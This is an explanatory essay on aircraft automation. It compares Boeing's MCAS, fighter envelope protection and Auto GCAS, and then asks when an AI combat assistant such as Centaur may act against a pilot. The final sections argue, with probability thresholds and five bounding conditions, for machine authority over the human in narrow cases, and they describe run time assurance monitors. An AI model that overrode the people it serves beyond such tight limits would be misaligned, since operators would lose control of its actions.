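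| | Original MAX | Rebuilt MAX | KC-46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanes or sensors used | One | Two, or one after a detected electrical fault | At least two |
| Commands | Can repeat after the pilot trims | One per high-angle event | One per activation |
| Total nose-down movement | Can exceed what the elevator can counter | Leaves enough elevator to control pitch | Limited |
| Pulling the column back | Doesn't stop MCAS | Doesn't stop MCAS | Stops MCAS |

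MCAS on the rebuilt MAX now matches the KC-46 tanker's version in everything except the column override. The KC-46 shows that Boeing could build an MCAS with a natural override, but not that the same override would work on the MAX. The two aircraft may need MCAS for different manoeuvres, so an override that suits one could defeat MCAS's purpose on the other.

Commenters also asked for the older cutout switches. On earlier 737s, one switch stopped automatic trim and the other stopped the pilots' electric trim. On the MAX, either switch stops both. With the older layout, the Ethiopian crew could in principle have disabled MCAS and still trimmed with their thumb switches instead of the hand wheel. But the procedure on those earlier aircraft required pilots to move both switches, so the older layout would have helped only with a new procedure.

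The FAA declined the change to separate switches because the software now switches off a faulty MCAS by itself and leaves the pilots' electric trim working. This covers the failures the designers have identified, but separate switches would also have helped if they had missed one.

### What regulators assume about pilots

Boeing's original assessment relied on the crew responding promptly and correctly. For the redesign, the FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing asked the FAA to clarify the word "timeliness", because every abnormal event calls for a reasonably timely response. The FAA kept its wording because controlling the old design had depended on quick action.

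Boeing's original simulator tests had left out some effects of a failed vane, including a false stick shaker. For the redesign, the FAA tested these effects in critical phases of flight such as take-off. Boeing and the FAA also ran simulator evaluations with airline crews chosen to represent the range of pilots who would fly the aircraft.

These requirements applied to one aircraft, but the NTSB (2019) had asked for wider changes. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included three main demands:

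- Manufacturers of all US-certified airliners should revisit assessments that assume an immediate, correct response to an unwanted control movement. They should account for every alert the crew might face at the same time.
- The FAA should develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, write them into its rules, and re-examine the response assumptions its guidance already permits.
- The FAA should set standards for tools that help pilots identify the most urgent problem among several alerts, and then require such tools on airliners.

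Congress also added requirements for safety assessments and human-factors evaluations through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Ryan reports that the 737-10 is the first commercial aircraft certified under all of them. When the FAA (2026) approved the smaller MAX-7 in August, it said it had required changes to the flight control software and crew alerts that addressed the Act and NTSB recommendations.

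In August 2024 the FAA issued a broader rule on system safety assessments. It made the criteria more consistent across aircraft systems and stricter about latent failures, which stay hidden until another fault exposes them. The rule addresses these failures more directly than it addresses slow reactions by crews.

*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an analysis on the US Senate Commerce Committee's website, argues that the original MCAS broke existing rules, so a lack of rules may not have been the main problem. One of those rules requires an aircraft to remain safe after any single flight-control failure "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength". The analysis also says that Boeing's case for compliance assumed unreasonably short response times.

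The NTSB, by contrast, had found Boeing's assumptions consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Both views could be partly right, because the rule required a safe outcome, while the guidance let a manufacturer demonstrate one by assuming that pilots would respond within seconds. If so, re-examining those assumptions matters more than adding another general safety requirement.

The same analysis criticises the FAA for accepting new procedures and training in place of an alerting system that meets current standards. Congress had set a deadline for modern cockpit alerts but waived it for the MAX 7 and MAX 10 in December 2022, as Reuters reporter Shepardson notes. Congress instead required retrofits of the angle-of-attack system and the means to silence warnings. These remove some false alerts at the source, but they don't rank the alerts that remain. In 2020 the FAA's advisory board, which judged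 the new MCAS safe, still asked Boeing for a longer-term way to give the airspeed-disagreement alert the right priority.

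## Military systems that already take control from pilots

A fighter's computers intervene in the pilot's control of the aircraft more often than an airliner's do. They keep the aircraft within set limits in almost every hard turn, and on several types they also take over for a few seconds when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Like MCAS, this ground-avoidance system issues its own commands. It has far more authority than MCAS had, and pilots have mostly welcomed it.

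### Limits on fighters and ways past them

The F-16 is unstable in pitch at subsonic speeds, so its computers constantly move the tail to keep it under control. With a light load, they allow up to 9 g until the angle of attack reaches roughly 15 degrees, then reduce the allowance to 1 g at the limit of about 25 degrees. Heavy bombs or fuel tanks make the aircraft easier to lose control of, so the pilot sets a switch that lowers the limits when carrying them. The pilot can't exceed the limits by pulling harder. The stick responds to pressure and hardly moves, so it would probably suit soft limits no better than an Airbus sidestick does.

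The Eurofighter Typhoon's designers call its envelope protection "carefree handling". The pilot can move the stick as far and as fast as they like, and the computers keep the aircraft within limits, which they adjust for fuel and weapons. This is valuable in a dogfight, where the pilot is often looking over a shoulder at the opponent rather than at the instruments. The Typhoon also has an automatic low-speed recovery system. It warns the pilot first, and if the pilot doesn't react, it adds thrust and flies the aircraft back to a safe speed.

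Other fighters let the pilot exceed the load limit. The F/A-18 Hornet normally limits the load to 7.5 g, but a pilot holding the stick almost fully back can press a switch on the stick to raise the limit by a third, to about 10 g. This switch is similar to the button that Rogers proposed for airliners. The French Rafale reportedly has a stop in the stick's travel at 9 g, and a pilot who pulls past it can reach about 11 g.

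The benefit is easy to estimate. In a level turn, the rate of turn is

ω = (g/V) · √(n² − 1)

At 250 m/s (about 490 knots), an aircraft turns at 20 degrees per second at 9 g and 25 at 11 g. A pilot evading a missile would accept a strained airframe for the extra 5 degrees per second. On an ordinary training flight, the same load would wear out the structure without any benefit, so it makes sense to have both a g limit and a way for the pilot to exceed it.

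Exceeding the angle-of-attack limit is seldom useful, but the F-16 has an override for that too. If the pilot runs out of speed in a steep climb, the tail becomes ineffective and the aircraft can drift past the limit into a deep stall. The computers then hold the tail fully nose-down regardless of stick input, but this isn't always enough to lower the nose. The pilot can regain control of the tail by holding down the manual pitch override switch, then rock the nose up and down until it drops.

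None of these limits prevents the pilot from passing out. High g drains blood from the brain, and carefree handling may add to the danger because it lets a pilot reach 9 g very quickly. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), a pilot who passes out is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover.

### How Auto GCAS works

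The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed for pilots who have passed out, lost track of which way is up, or fixated on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to working aircraft flying into the ground.

Engineers began work on it in 1984, on an experimental F-16. The first version measured height with a radar altimeter, which looks down and can't see a mountain ahead. Between 1990 and 1992 they moved to a stored digital map of the terrain. The system in service works as follows, according to Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*:

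1. The navigation system places the aircraft on the terrain map.
2. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an emergency recovery started now.
3. It builds a profile of the ground ahead, based on the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
4. It compares the path with the profile, over and over.
5. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the computer rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls 5 g.
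6. As soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain, control returns to the pilot.

If z(t) is the aircraft's predicted height t seconds into a recovery and T(t) is the height of the ground below it, the system acts when

min [z(t) − T(t)] ≤ b

where the minimum is over the whole recovery and b is a buffer for errors. The trigger therefore depends on whether the aircraft could still escape, not on how high it is. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no amount of braking will save it.

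The designers ranked three requirements: first do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then do not impede the mission, and only then avoid collisions. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that collision avoidance comes last because pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, and it then protects nobody. For example, a cautious design that prevented every crash while it was on, but that pilots left on for only 60 percent of their flying, would prevent about 60 percent of crashes. A design that prevented 98 percent and stayed on all the time would prevent far more.

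The ranking also means that Auto GCAS shouldn't act if a sensor or other system it needs has failed, even though the aircraft may be heading for the ground.

The pilot can override a recovery in progress or switch the system off. Two arrow-like marks on the head-up display, the glass screen in the pilot's forward view, move toward each other as an automatic recovery approaches. A conscious pilot can therefore see it coming and usually avoid it by turning or climbing.

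### Why it acts at the last moment

The height an aircraft loses in a pull-out is approximately

h = V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

where γ is the dive angle. This is a slightly simpler version of the formula applied earlier to the China Airlines dive. At 250 m/s, in a 30-degree dive and with a 5 g pull, the aircraft loses about 210 metres. It is also descending at 125 metres per second, so a pilot who takes 1.5 seconds to react loses about 190 metres more. The delay costs almost as much height as the recovery itself.

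An aircraft that is banked or upside down must roll first. If that takes one second, it costs at least another 125 metres.

A system that gives pilots time to react has to warn them early, which annoys those who already have the situation under control. To find out how early is too early, test pilots flew toward terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Earlier work had looked for a minimum height, but time matched the pilots' thresholds better. Pilots accepted a recovery if it was aggressive and started no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

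Other research had found that even pilots aware of the situation need at least 2 seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. Niedober and colleagues conclude that a nuisance-free warning system is impossible, because pilots need a warning at least 2 seconds ahead but accept one at most 1.5 seconds ahead. The next table shows the corresponding heights above flat ground for a 5 g recovery at 250 m/s with the wings already level.

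| Dive angle | Last possible start | Earliest start pilots accept | Warning a pilot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 6 m | 39 m | 50 m |
| 30° | 213 m | 401 m | 463 m |
| 60° | 796 m | 1,121 m | 1,229 m |

In every row, a warning early enough for the pilot to react would come at a height where pilots would still consider it premature. An automatic recovery doesn't have to wait for the pilot to react, so it can start between the first two heights.

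Acting later also reduces nuisance activations disproportionately. Suppose pilots who dive at the ground on purpose begin their own pull-up an average of 4 seconds before the last possible moment, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 second. In 1,000 dives, a system that acted 3 seconds before that moment would interrupt about 160. One that acted at 1.5 seconds would interrupt about 6, and one that acted at half a second would probably interrupt none.

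The designers couldn't wait until zero because the map, the navigation and the predicted recovery all contain errors. Together, those errors had to fit within the 1.5 seconds. This limit is tightest in low, shallow flight. In a 5-degree dive, 1.5 seconds corresponds to only 33 metres of height. If the aircraft is 100 metres from where the computer places it, over ground that slopes at 20 degrees, the ground is 36 metres higher or lower than expected, which alone exceeds the limit. Good terrain data therefore do as much to prevent nuisance activations as a good control law does.

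### Tests and saves

The final test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. If those recoveries were typical of real ones, the failure rate is probably below about 0.2 percent. But test crews choose their conditions, and a real emergency may combine an unusual attitude with a damaged sensor or a map error.

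The Air Force began fielding Auto GCAS on F-16s in late 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor radioed "two recover" three times, and the cockpit voice warned him of his altitude. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the rate it had been falling, it would have lost nearly 11,000 feet in the average 12 seconds of unconsciousness, and no warning from the aircraft or his instructor could have saved him.

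Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* describes two similar cases over Nevada, in which the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. Even a system that waits until the last moment may engage as high as 2,600 feet, or about 792 metres. The table gives 796 metres as the lowest height at which a pull-up from a 60-degree dive can start.

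In the latest dated count, from April 2022, the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Disorientation was the most common cause. The Aviationist still gave the same figure in November 2025, so the total may well be higher now.

Other counts differ slightly. A Lockheed Martin page lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both pages are undated, and the differences probably reflect when each organisation last updated its count and which incidents it had confirmed.

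It is usually hard to prove that a safety system prevented an accident, but these saves are better evidence than most safety statistics because the system activates so late. A correct activation means that the aircraft was within about 1.5 seconds of the point where a 5 g recovery could no longer save it. A conscious pilot might still have pulled up in that time, but an unconscious one could not.

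The public counts of saves don't include nuisance activations, so they can't show how many unnecessary recoveries pilots experience for each real one. Evidence on nuisance activations comes mostly from flight tests and pilots' opinions of the system.

### What pilots think of it

Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, the marks on the display, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their training.

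Niedober and colleagues asked people how much automation they would accept on a ten-point scale. Sixty-five percent of the test pilots and 80 percent of the 15 engineers in the study chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then has to tell the human what it did.

Test pilots have seen the system work many times, so they may trust it more than squadron pilots would. A later study, *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), partly addresses this through a year of interviews with operational F-16 pilots. These pilots generally received the system well and trusted it, although some factors reduced their trust.

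Too much trust is also a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to save them every time may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The marks on the display could encourage this, because they show how close to the ground a pilot can go before the system acts. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they did before. If pilots start to rely on the system routinely, it will activate more often and lose some of its benefit.

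### Crashes it did not prevent

Many of the crashes that people cite in favour of Auto GCAS involved aircraft without it. In 2001 an F-16 from Edwards flew into the ground, killing Major Aaron George and a photographer, Judson Brohmer. According to the U.S. Air Force, the commander of George's squadron, which later tested Auto GCAS, has said that the system could have saved them. On 9 April 2019 a Japanese F-35A dived into the Pacific at night, and Japan's defence ministry concluded that the pilot had probably become disoriented. The U.S. Air Force started installing Auto GCAS in its own F-35As three months later.

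Auto GCAS also can't help when the pilot has switched it off, when a failure has disabled it, or when the aircraft no longer responds properly to its controls, as with the F-35A at Eielson that switched to its ground control mode in flight. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground. That figure comes from analysing past accidents and applies only when the system is on and has good data.

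The bigger limitation is that some aircraft don't have the system. In 2022 all active F-22s and nearly all Air Force F-35As had it, but only about two thirds of F-16s did, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version in May 2026.

### The F-35 and Navy versions

The F-35 received Auto GCAS seven years earlier than planned, according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019). NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy* describes how test crews flew an F-35C low through West Virginia to check for false collision warnings. The F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of a fleet of more than 3,200 aircraft.

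*Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* (Host) reports that the F-35 version prompts the pilot first and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes the US Navy's system for older F/A-18 Hornets, which gives visual and audible warnings and, if the pilot doesn't respond, levels the wings and pulls up. The system can't add thrust because the Hornet has manual throttles. Two squadrons flew 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025, including 16 over desert and mountains to look for nuisance activations. They found only minor anomalies, and the Navy planned to begin the rollout in 2026.

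Any system that warns the pilot before taking control will give some unnecessary warnings. A designer can accept these and still hold the automatic recovery until the last moment, because an unwanted voice message distracts the pilot slightly, whereas an unwanted 5 g pull can ruin an attack. But pilots have switched off terrain warnings that sounded too often, and if the same switch controlled the recovery, they would have turned that off too.

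The Navy was slow to adopt automatic recovery. It has acknowledged that the technology could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). In October 2024 an EA-18G, an electronic-warfare version of the newer F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, hit terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members. Its warning system could alert the crew to terrain but could not pull the aircraft up. The Navy is now set to install Auto GCAS on the Super Hornet and the EA-18G, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

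### Auto GCAS and MCAS compared

Auto GCAS and the original MCAS both moved the controls without a pilot's command, but they differed in almost every other respect.

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A predicted recovery would barely clear the terrain | One vane reads a high angle of attack |
| What it does | Rolls to wings level and pulls 5 g | Trims nose-down by up to 2.5° per command |
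| Duration | Until the aircraft is clear of the terrain | Up to about 9 seconds, and again after the pilot trims if the reading stays high |
| Override | Pilot can override the recovery | Trim switches stop the current command, but pulling the column doesn't |
| Shut-off | Leaves the normal controls working | Also removes the pilots' electric trim |
| Pilot knowledge | Pilots know about it and can see an activation coming | Airline pilots' manuals didn't explain it before the first accident |

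Auto GCAS has much more short-term authority than MCAS had. It commands a violent 5 g pull, whereas a pilot who reacted promptly could trim out a single MCAS command. Authority alone therefore doesn't explain why Auto GCAS saved aircraft while MCAS led to crashes.

The danger of a false activation depends a good deal on which way it moves the aircraft. A false Auto GCAS activation usually takes the aircraft away from the ground and gives the pilot time to respond, whereas a false MCAS activation drove the aircraft toward the ground, often at low height. A false pull-up can still cause harm, because it could take a fighter into the path of another aircraft or expose it to a missile. This is one reason to rank avoiding harm above avoiding collisions.

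Auto GCAS and MCAS also differ in how their interventions end. Auto GCAS stops when the predicted danger has passed, which its own manoeuvre normally achieves. With a stuck vane, MCAS could not lower the reading that had triggered it. Auto GCAS could have a similar problem if its map showed a mountain that wasn't there, but the pilot could switch the system off without losing anything needed to fly the aircraft.

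Boeing and the Auto GCAS engineers also made opposite assumptions about pilots. Boeing relied on crews to correct a false MCAS command within about 4 seconds. The Auto GCAS engineers found that waiting even 2 seconds for an alert pilot was too long, and they designed a recovery that works without pilot input.

Part of the advantage comes from the task. A computer can predict a crash into the ground from a map and a few equations, and almost no pilot wants one. Auto GCAS also contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes, so engineers could work out beforehand when it would act and what it would do. A learned assistant that judged tactics would have neither advantage.

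## When a combat AI assistant may act against the pilot

The AI agents now flying on fighters learned their tactics in simulators, so their makers can't list in advance everything they might do. In the public trials so far, a pilot has handed control to the agent and could take it back. An assistant that acts against the pilot would take control without the pilot's consent, which needs a stronger justification.

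### What was flying in late 2026

Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, first flew on a Gripen E fighter on 28 May 2025. Helsing trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to improve its score. Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E*, lists its inputs as the mission plan, rules of engagement, sensor data and command-and-control tasks, and its outputs as manoeuvring, engaging targets and coordinating with other aircraft. In the first flights, it manoeuvred the aircraft for long-range missile combat, in one case against a crewed Gripen D, and signalled when the pilot should fire.

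Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* mentions that a safety pilot on board could take over, but does not explain how. Saab test pilot Marcus Wandt, who flew with Centaur, reported that it used the full flight envelope without exceeding operating limits or causing disconnects, according to Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025). The mention of disconnects suggests that the aircraft can also disconnect the agent automatically.

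The Gripen E separates mission software from flight-critical software, which lets Saab update an agent within days without affecting the certification of the flight controls. The separation should also keep a fault in the agent from corrupting the control laws, but it can't make the agent's commands sensible. An agent could fly a working aircraft into the path of a missile without exceeding any flight-envelope limit, just as MCAS brought down two aircraft whose trim motors did what the software commanded.

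Saab also trains its own agents. *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (AIN, 2026) reports that they have flown on the Gripen E for about two years, on tasks such as assessing battle damage and denying an area to the enemy. *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (Felstead, 2026) dates the first flights to 2025. Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, said in October 2026 that the agents were ready for operational use, and that Sweden might need "months, or single digits of years" to absorb them.

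The main US testbed is the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. In 2023 an AI agent flew it in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, with a pilot on board as a failsafe, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said in 2024 that the safety pilots could disengage the AI but never needed to during the dogfights.

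More recently, agents using an infrared sensor flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the aircraft followed AI commands within user limits. Safety pilots still fly on board, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

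The work has also moved to ordinary F-16s, and tests have begun on aircraft modified so that AI agents can fly them (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). DARPA (2026) calls this testing "human-on-the-loop", which normally means a person supervises and can step in but doesn't approve each action.

Europe's next crewed fighters are further off, so their designers still have time to decide how a pilot would disengage an assistant. Britain, Italy and Japan want the fighter from their Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in service by 2035. France, Germany and Spain planned the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) for about 2040, but Dassault and Airbus spent much of 2025 disputing who should lead work on the crewed aircraft. Army Recognition names both programmes as possible users of technology like Centaur.

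These trials show that an agent can fly a fighter through demanding tasks, but they don't measure how reliably it could recognise a mistake by a pilot who is flying.

### The argument for machine authority

Inagaki warned that hard protection in a car could block the least bad swerve, but he has also argued for giving machines authority in some situations. He did so in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (2012), written with Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who helped devise the standard scale of automation levels. They argue that people sometimes can't use their authority in time, and so object to the view, often held by designers, that the human must always have the final say.

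Inagaki and Sheridan consider cases where a person fails to do what the situation requires or does something it rules out. A machine that detects either problem can warn the person. If the warning would leave too little time to respond, a designer who insists on human authority is accepting the accident. Because the machine can also misjudge the situation, Inagaki and Sheridan use a probability model to defend letting it take over.

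A simpler rule shows the trade-off. Let p be the probability that the pilot is wrong and the aircraft needs intervention, given everything the assistant has measured. Let L_false be the loss from a wrong intervention and L_miss the loss from a missed one. The expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false if the assistant acts and p × L_miss if it doesn't, so it should act when

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

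The probability p is easy to overestimate when emergencies are rare. Suppose 1 situation in 10,000 needs intervention, and the assistant detects 99 percent of those but raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the others. In a million situations, 100 need intervention. The assistant catches 99 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its interventions are right.

Whether 9 percent is good enough depends on the losses. The next table gives them in arbitrary units.

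| Loss from a wrong intervention | Loss from a missed one | Threshold | Total loss per million situations if the assistant acts | Total loss if it never acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | about 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 100 | 17% | about 20,100 | 10,000 |

In the first row, the assistant should act even though it is wrong ten times out of eleven. In the second row, an assistant that catches 99 percent of dangerous situations does twice as much harm as having no assistant. Better detection would hardly help, because the assistant already misses only one case in a hundred. The designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate by slightly more than half to make intervention worthwhile.

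They could also make the assistant wait. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 deliberate dives, a system would have interrupted about 160 if it acted 3 seconds before the last possible moment, and about 6 if it acted 1.5 seconds before. If we add one dive in which the pilot is unconscious, 1 in 161 interventions is correct at 3 seconds (0.6 percent), and 1 in 7 at 1.5 seconds (14 percent). With the same sensors, waiting raises the share of correct interventions because most of the pilots who were in control have pulled up by the later time.

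The formula is only as accurate as its inputs, and nobody can measure the loss from an aborted attack as exactly as a trim rate. Reasonable people will disagree about that loss. The formula is still useful because a designer who applies it must state how much harm a wrong intervention would do. Boeing underestimated that harm for MCAS because it assumed pilots would quickly undo a false command.

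### Conditions for acting

The civil accidents and the success of Auto GCAS suggest five conditions for letting an assistant act against a pilot:

1. The pilot has no time to act. Auto GCAS takes over when even an alert pilot could barely respond to a warning. If there are 10 seconds to spare, the assistant should use them to warn.
2. Independent data confirm the danger. The original MCAS used one vane, and two frozen vanes outvoted a good one on the Lufthansa A321. The second source should fail for different reasons from the first.
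3. The action is bounded and brief, with a cap on the total as well as on each command. MCAS had a limit of 2.5 degrees per command, but it commanded about 25 degrees in five minutes on Lion Air 610.
4. The pilot can override it immediately, preferably with a natural movement, and keeps the normal controls afterwards. Pulling the column didn't stop MCAS, and the cutout switches also removed the pilots' electric trim.
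5. After a refusal, the system doesn't act again on the same evidence.

The first two conditions make an intervention more likely to be right, because they exclude cases where the pilot would have coped or a sensor has failed. The third and fourth reduce the harm when an intervention is wrong.

The fifth follows from treating the pilot's refusal as evidence that the pilot is right. Suppose that, of the 99 right and 1,000 wrong interventions in the example, pilots override 90 percent of the wrong ones but only 10 percent of the right ones, because most of the pilots in those cases are unconscious or realise their mistake. About 10 of the 910 overridden interventions would then be right, so the probability that the pilot is wrong would fall from 9 percent to 1.1 percent. If a second refusal were equally strong evidence, it would fall to about 0.1 percent, well below even the 1 percent threshold.

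MCAS handled this evidence backwards, since a pilot who trimmed against it only rearmed it.

However, a disoriented pilot may fight a correct recovery as hard as a healthy pilot fights a false one. In the China Airlines dive, for example, the captain turned the wheel further into the bank. If pilots who are wrong override the assistant 80 percent of the time, an override lowers the probability that the pilot is wrong only from 9 to 8 percent, which gives the assistant little reason to stop the recovery.

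The assistant may be unable to tell these two kinds of refusal apart. If it ignores both, the pilot can't stop a false activation, but if it respects both, some disoriented pilots will die in aircraft that could have saved them. Auto GCAS lets the pilot override it, and its record suggests that a system with an override can still save many aircraft. A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant act again only when something new has happened, such as a second sensor confirming the danger. The rebuilt MCAS follows a simple version of this rule, since it can't start another command until the angle of attack has fallen and risen again.

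### Applying the conditions

The same assistant could meet the conditions for one action and fail them for another.

| Action | Time for the pilot to decide | Harm from a wrong action | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the ground | Less than 2 seconds | Usually low | Take control, with an override |
| Fly for an unconscious pilot | The pilot can't decide | Usually low | Take control until the pilot responds |
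| Release flares | A few seconds | Low | Act, if the pilot has left the function on |
| Make an evasive turn | A few seconds | High | Act only if the pilot has enabled it |
| Redirect a wingman | Usually enough | Depends on the wingman's task | Ask first, except to prevent a collision |
| Release a weapon | Varies | Irreversible | Never act against the pilot's decision |

The strongest case for acting against the pilot is to avoid hitting the ground, but a learned assistant doesn't need to do this because a separate system with fixed logic already does. That system should also monitor the assistant, since an agent trained to beat an opponent can fly into the ground too. Hobbs and colleagues call this arrangement run time assurance, in which simple software monitors a more complex controller and takes over when the controller is about to break a safety limit.

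Taking control from an unconscious pilot is less of a conflict because the pilot can't object, but it is hard to know that the pilot is unconscious. A lack of stick movement isn't enough evidence, since the crew of the Airbus A340 over the Atlantic left the stick alone for 18 seconds while fully awake. The assistant could ask the pilot to press a button and check a second source, such as a camera that tracks the pilot's eyes.

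When a pilot blacks out, a "brief" intervention has to last longer than it does for Auto GCAS. A blackout and recovery take 27 seconds on average, and an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers almost 7 kilometres in that time. A single pull-up might not be enough over mountains, so the assistant may have to keep climbing. An unconscious pilot can slump against the stick, so a button press or a spoken reply may be a better way for the pilot to override the assistant than a natural movement of the controls.

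### Evading a missile

A pilot can have only seconds to evade a missile or avoid the ground, but missile warnings are less reliable than terrain maps because they depend on signals that an enemy can imitate. Missile evasion also has no manoeuvre as reliably safe as a pull-up. A hard turn away from one missile may take the aircraft toward another or into a wingman, and a pilot who isn't braced for the load may pass out.

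The threshold for acting depends on the response. If a hit is a loss of 1,000 and wasting a few flares is a loss of 1, the assistant should release flares whenever the probability of a real attack exceeds 0.1 percent. If an unnecessary violent turn is a loss of 200, because it spoils the pilot's own attack or exposes the aircraft, the threshold for turning is 17 percent. At a probability of 9 percent, the assistant should release flares and leave the turn to the pilot. Countermeasure dispensers with automatic modes are already in service, so letting the assistant release flares isn't a large step.

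A pilot could enable automatic turns before entering a dangerous area. The assistant would then be following the pilot's earlier instruction, even if the pilot objected when it acted. The pilot would still need to be able to override it immediately, since the situation may have changed.

An opponent can also exploit predictable evasion. Wandt observed Centaur feinting missile shots before attacking again. If the opposing aircraft's assistant turned away from every apparent launch, an agent like Centaur could learn to drive the aircraft off without firing. Training two agents against each other would probably reveal this weakness quickly, but it would also teach the attacker to exploit it.

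### Redirecting uncrewed wingmen

A future pilot may command several uncrewed aircraft through an assistant. The assistant might redirect one toward a better target or away from a threat. Even though this wouldn't move the pilot's own controls, it could do serious harm if the pilot was relying on that aircraft for protection and didn't know it had left.

If an order sends a wingman the wrong way at 250 metres per second for one minute, the wingman ends up 15 kilometres away. The pilot can cancel the order at once, but the wingman still needs at least another minute to fly back. Most tasking decisions leave time to ask the pilot, so the assistant should propose the change and wait for an answer. According to Felstead, Saab is developing language models to support communication between agents and their operators, which could make such questions quicker to ask and answer.

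An uncrewed wingman that is about to hit the crewed aircraft should move away without asking the pilot. It also makes sense to agree before take-off on what the wingman will do if it loses its link. In either case, it should end up doing something simple, such as holding at a safe distance.

In simulated combat, the AI agent Centaur outwitted human pilots several times while flying Helsing's uncrewed CA-1 Europa, according to n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026). The real aircraft is due to first fly in 2027. A good tactical record is a reason to consult an agent, but the pilot may be holding an uncrewed wingman back for a reason that isn't in the mission plan.

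### Releasing a weapon

Weapon release fails the third and fourth conditions almost by definition. Some missiles can take new guidance after launch, but a pilot generally can't call a weapon back. An error can also kill people uninvolved in the fight. If the harm from a wrong release is set at 1,000 and the harm from a missed shot at 10, the threshold is 99 percent, far above anything in the earlier example.

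The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve some of them before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a crewed platform against sudden or massed attacks. Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

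Neither policy directly settles a disagreement between a pilot and an assistant. Under the US wording, a commander could authorise an attack that a machine then completes without further approval. But if a pilot with authority over the weapon has just refused to fire, an assistant that fires anyway seems unlikely to meet either standard.

In the Centaur trials, the agent gave a cue and the pilot decided whether to fire. The agent's listed outputs go further and include delivering missiles. A customer would need to know exactly where the software requires the pilot's consent, because a small technical change could connect the agent's cue to the release command and let the agent fire without the pilot's decision.

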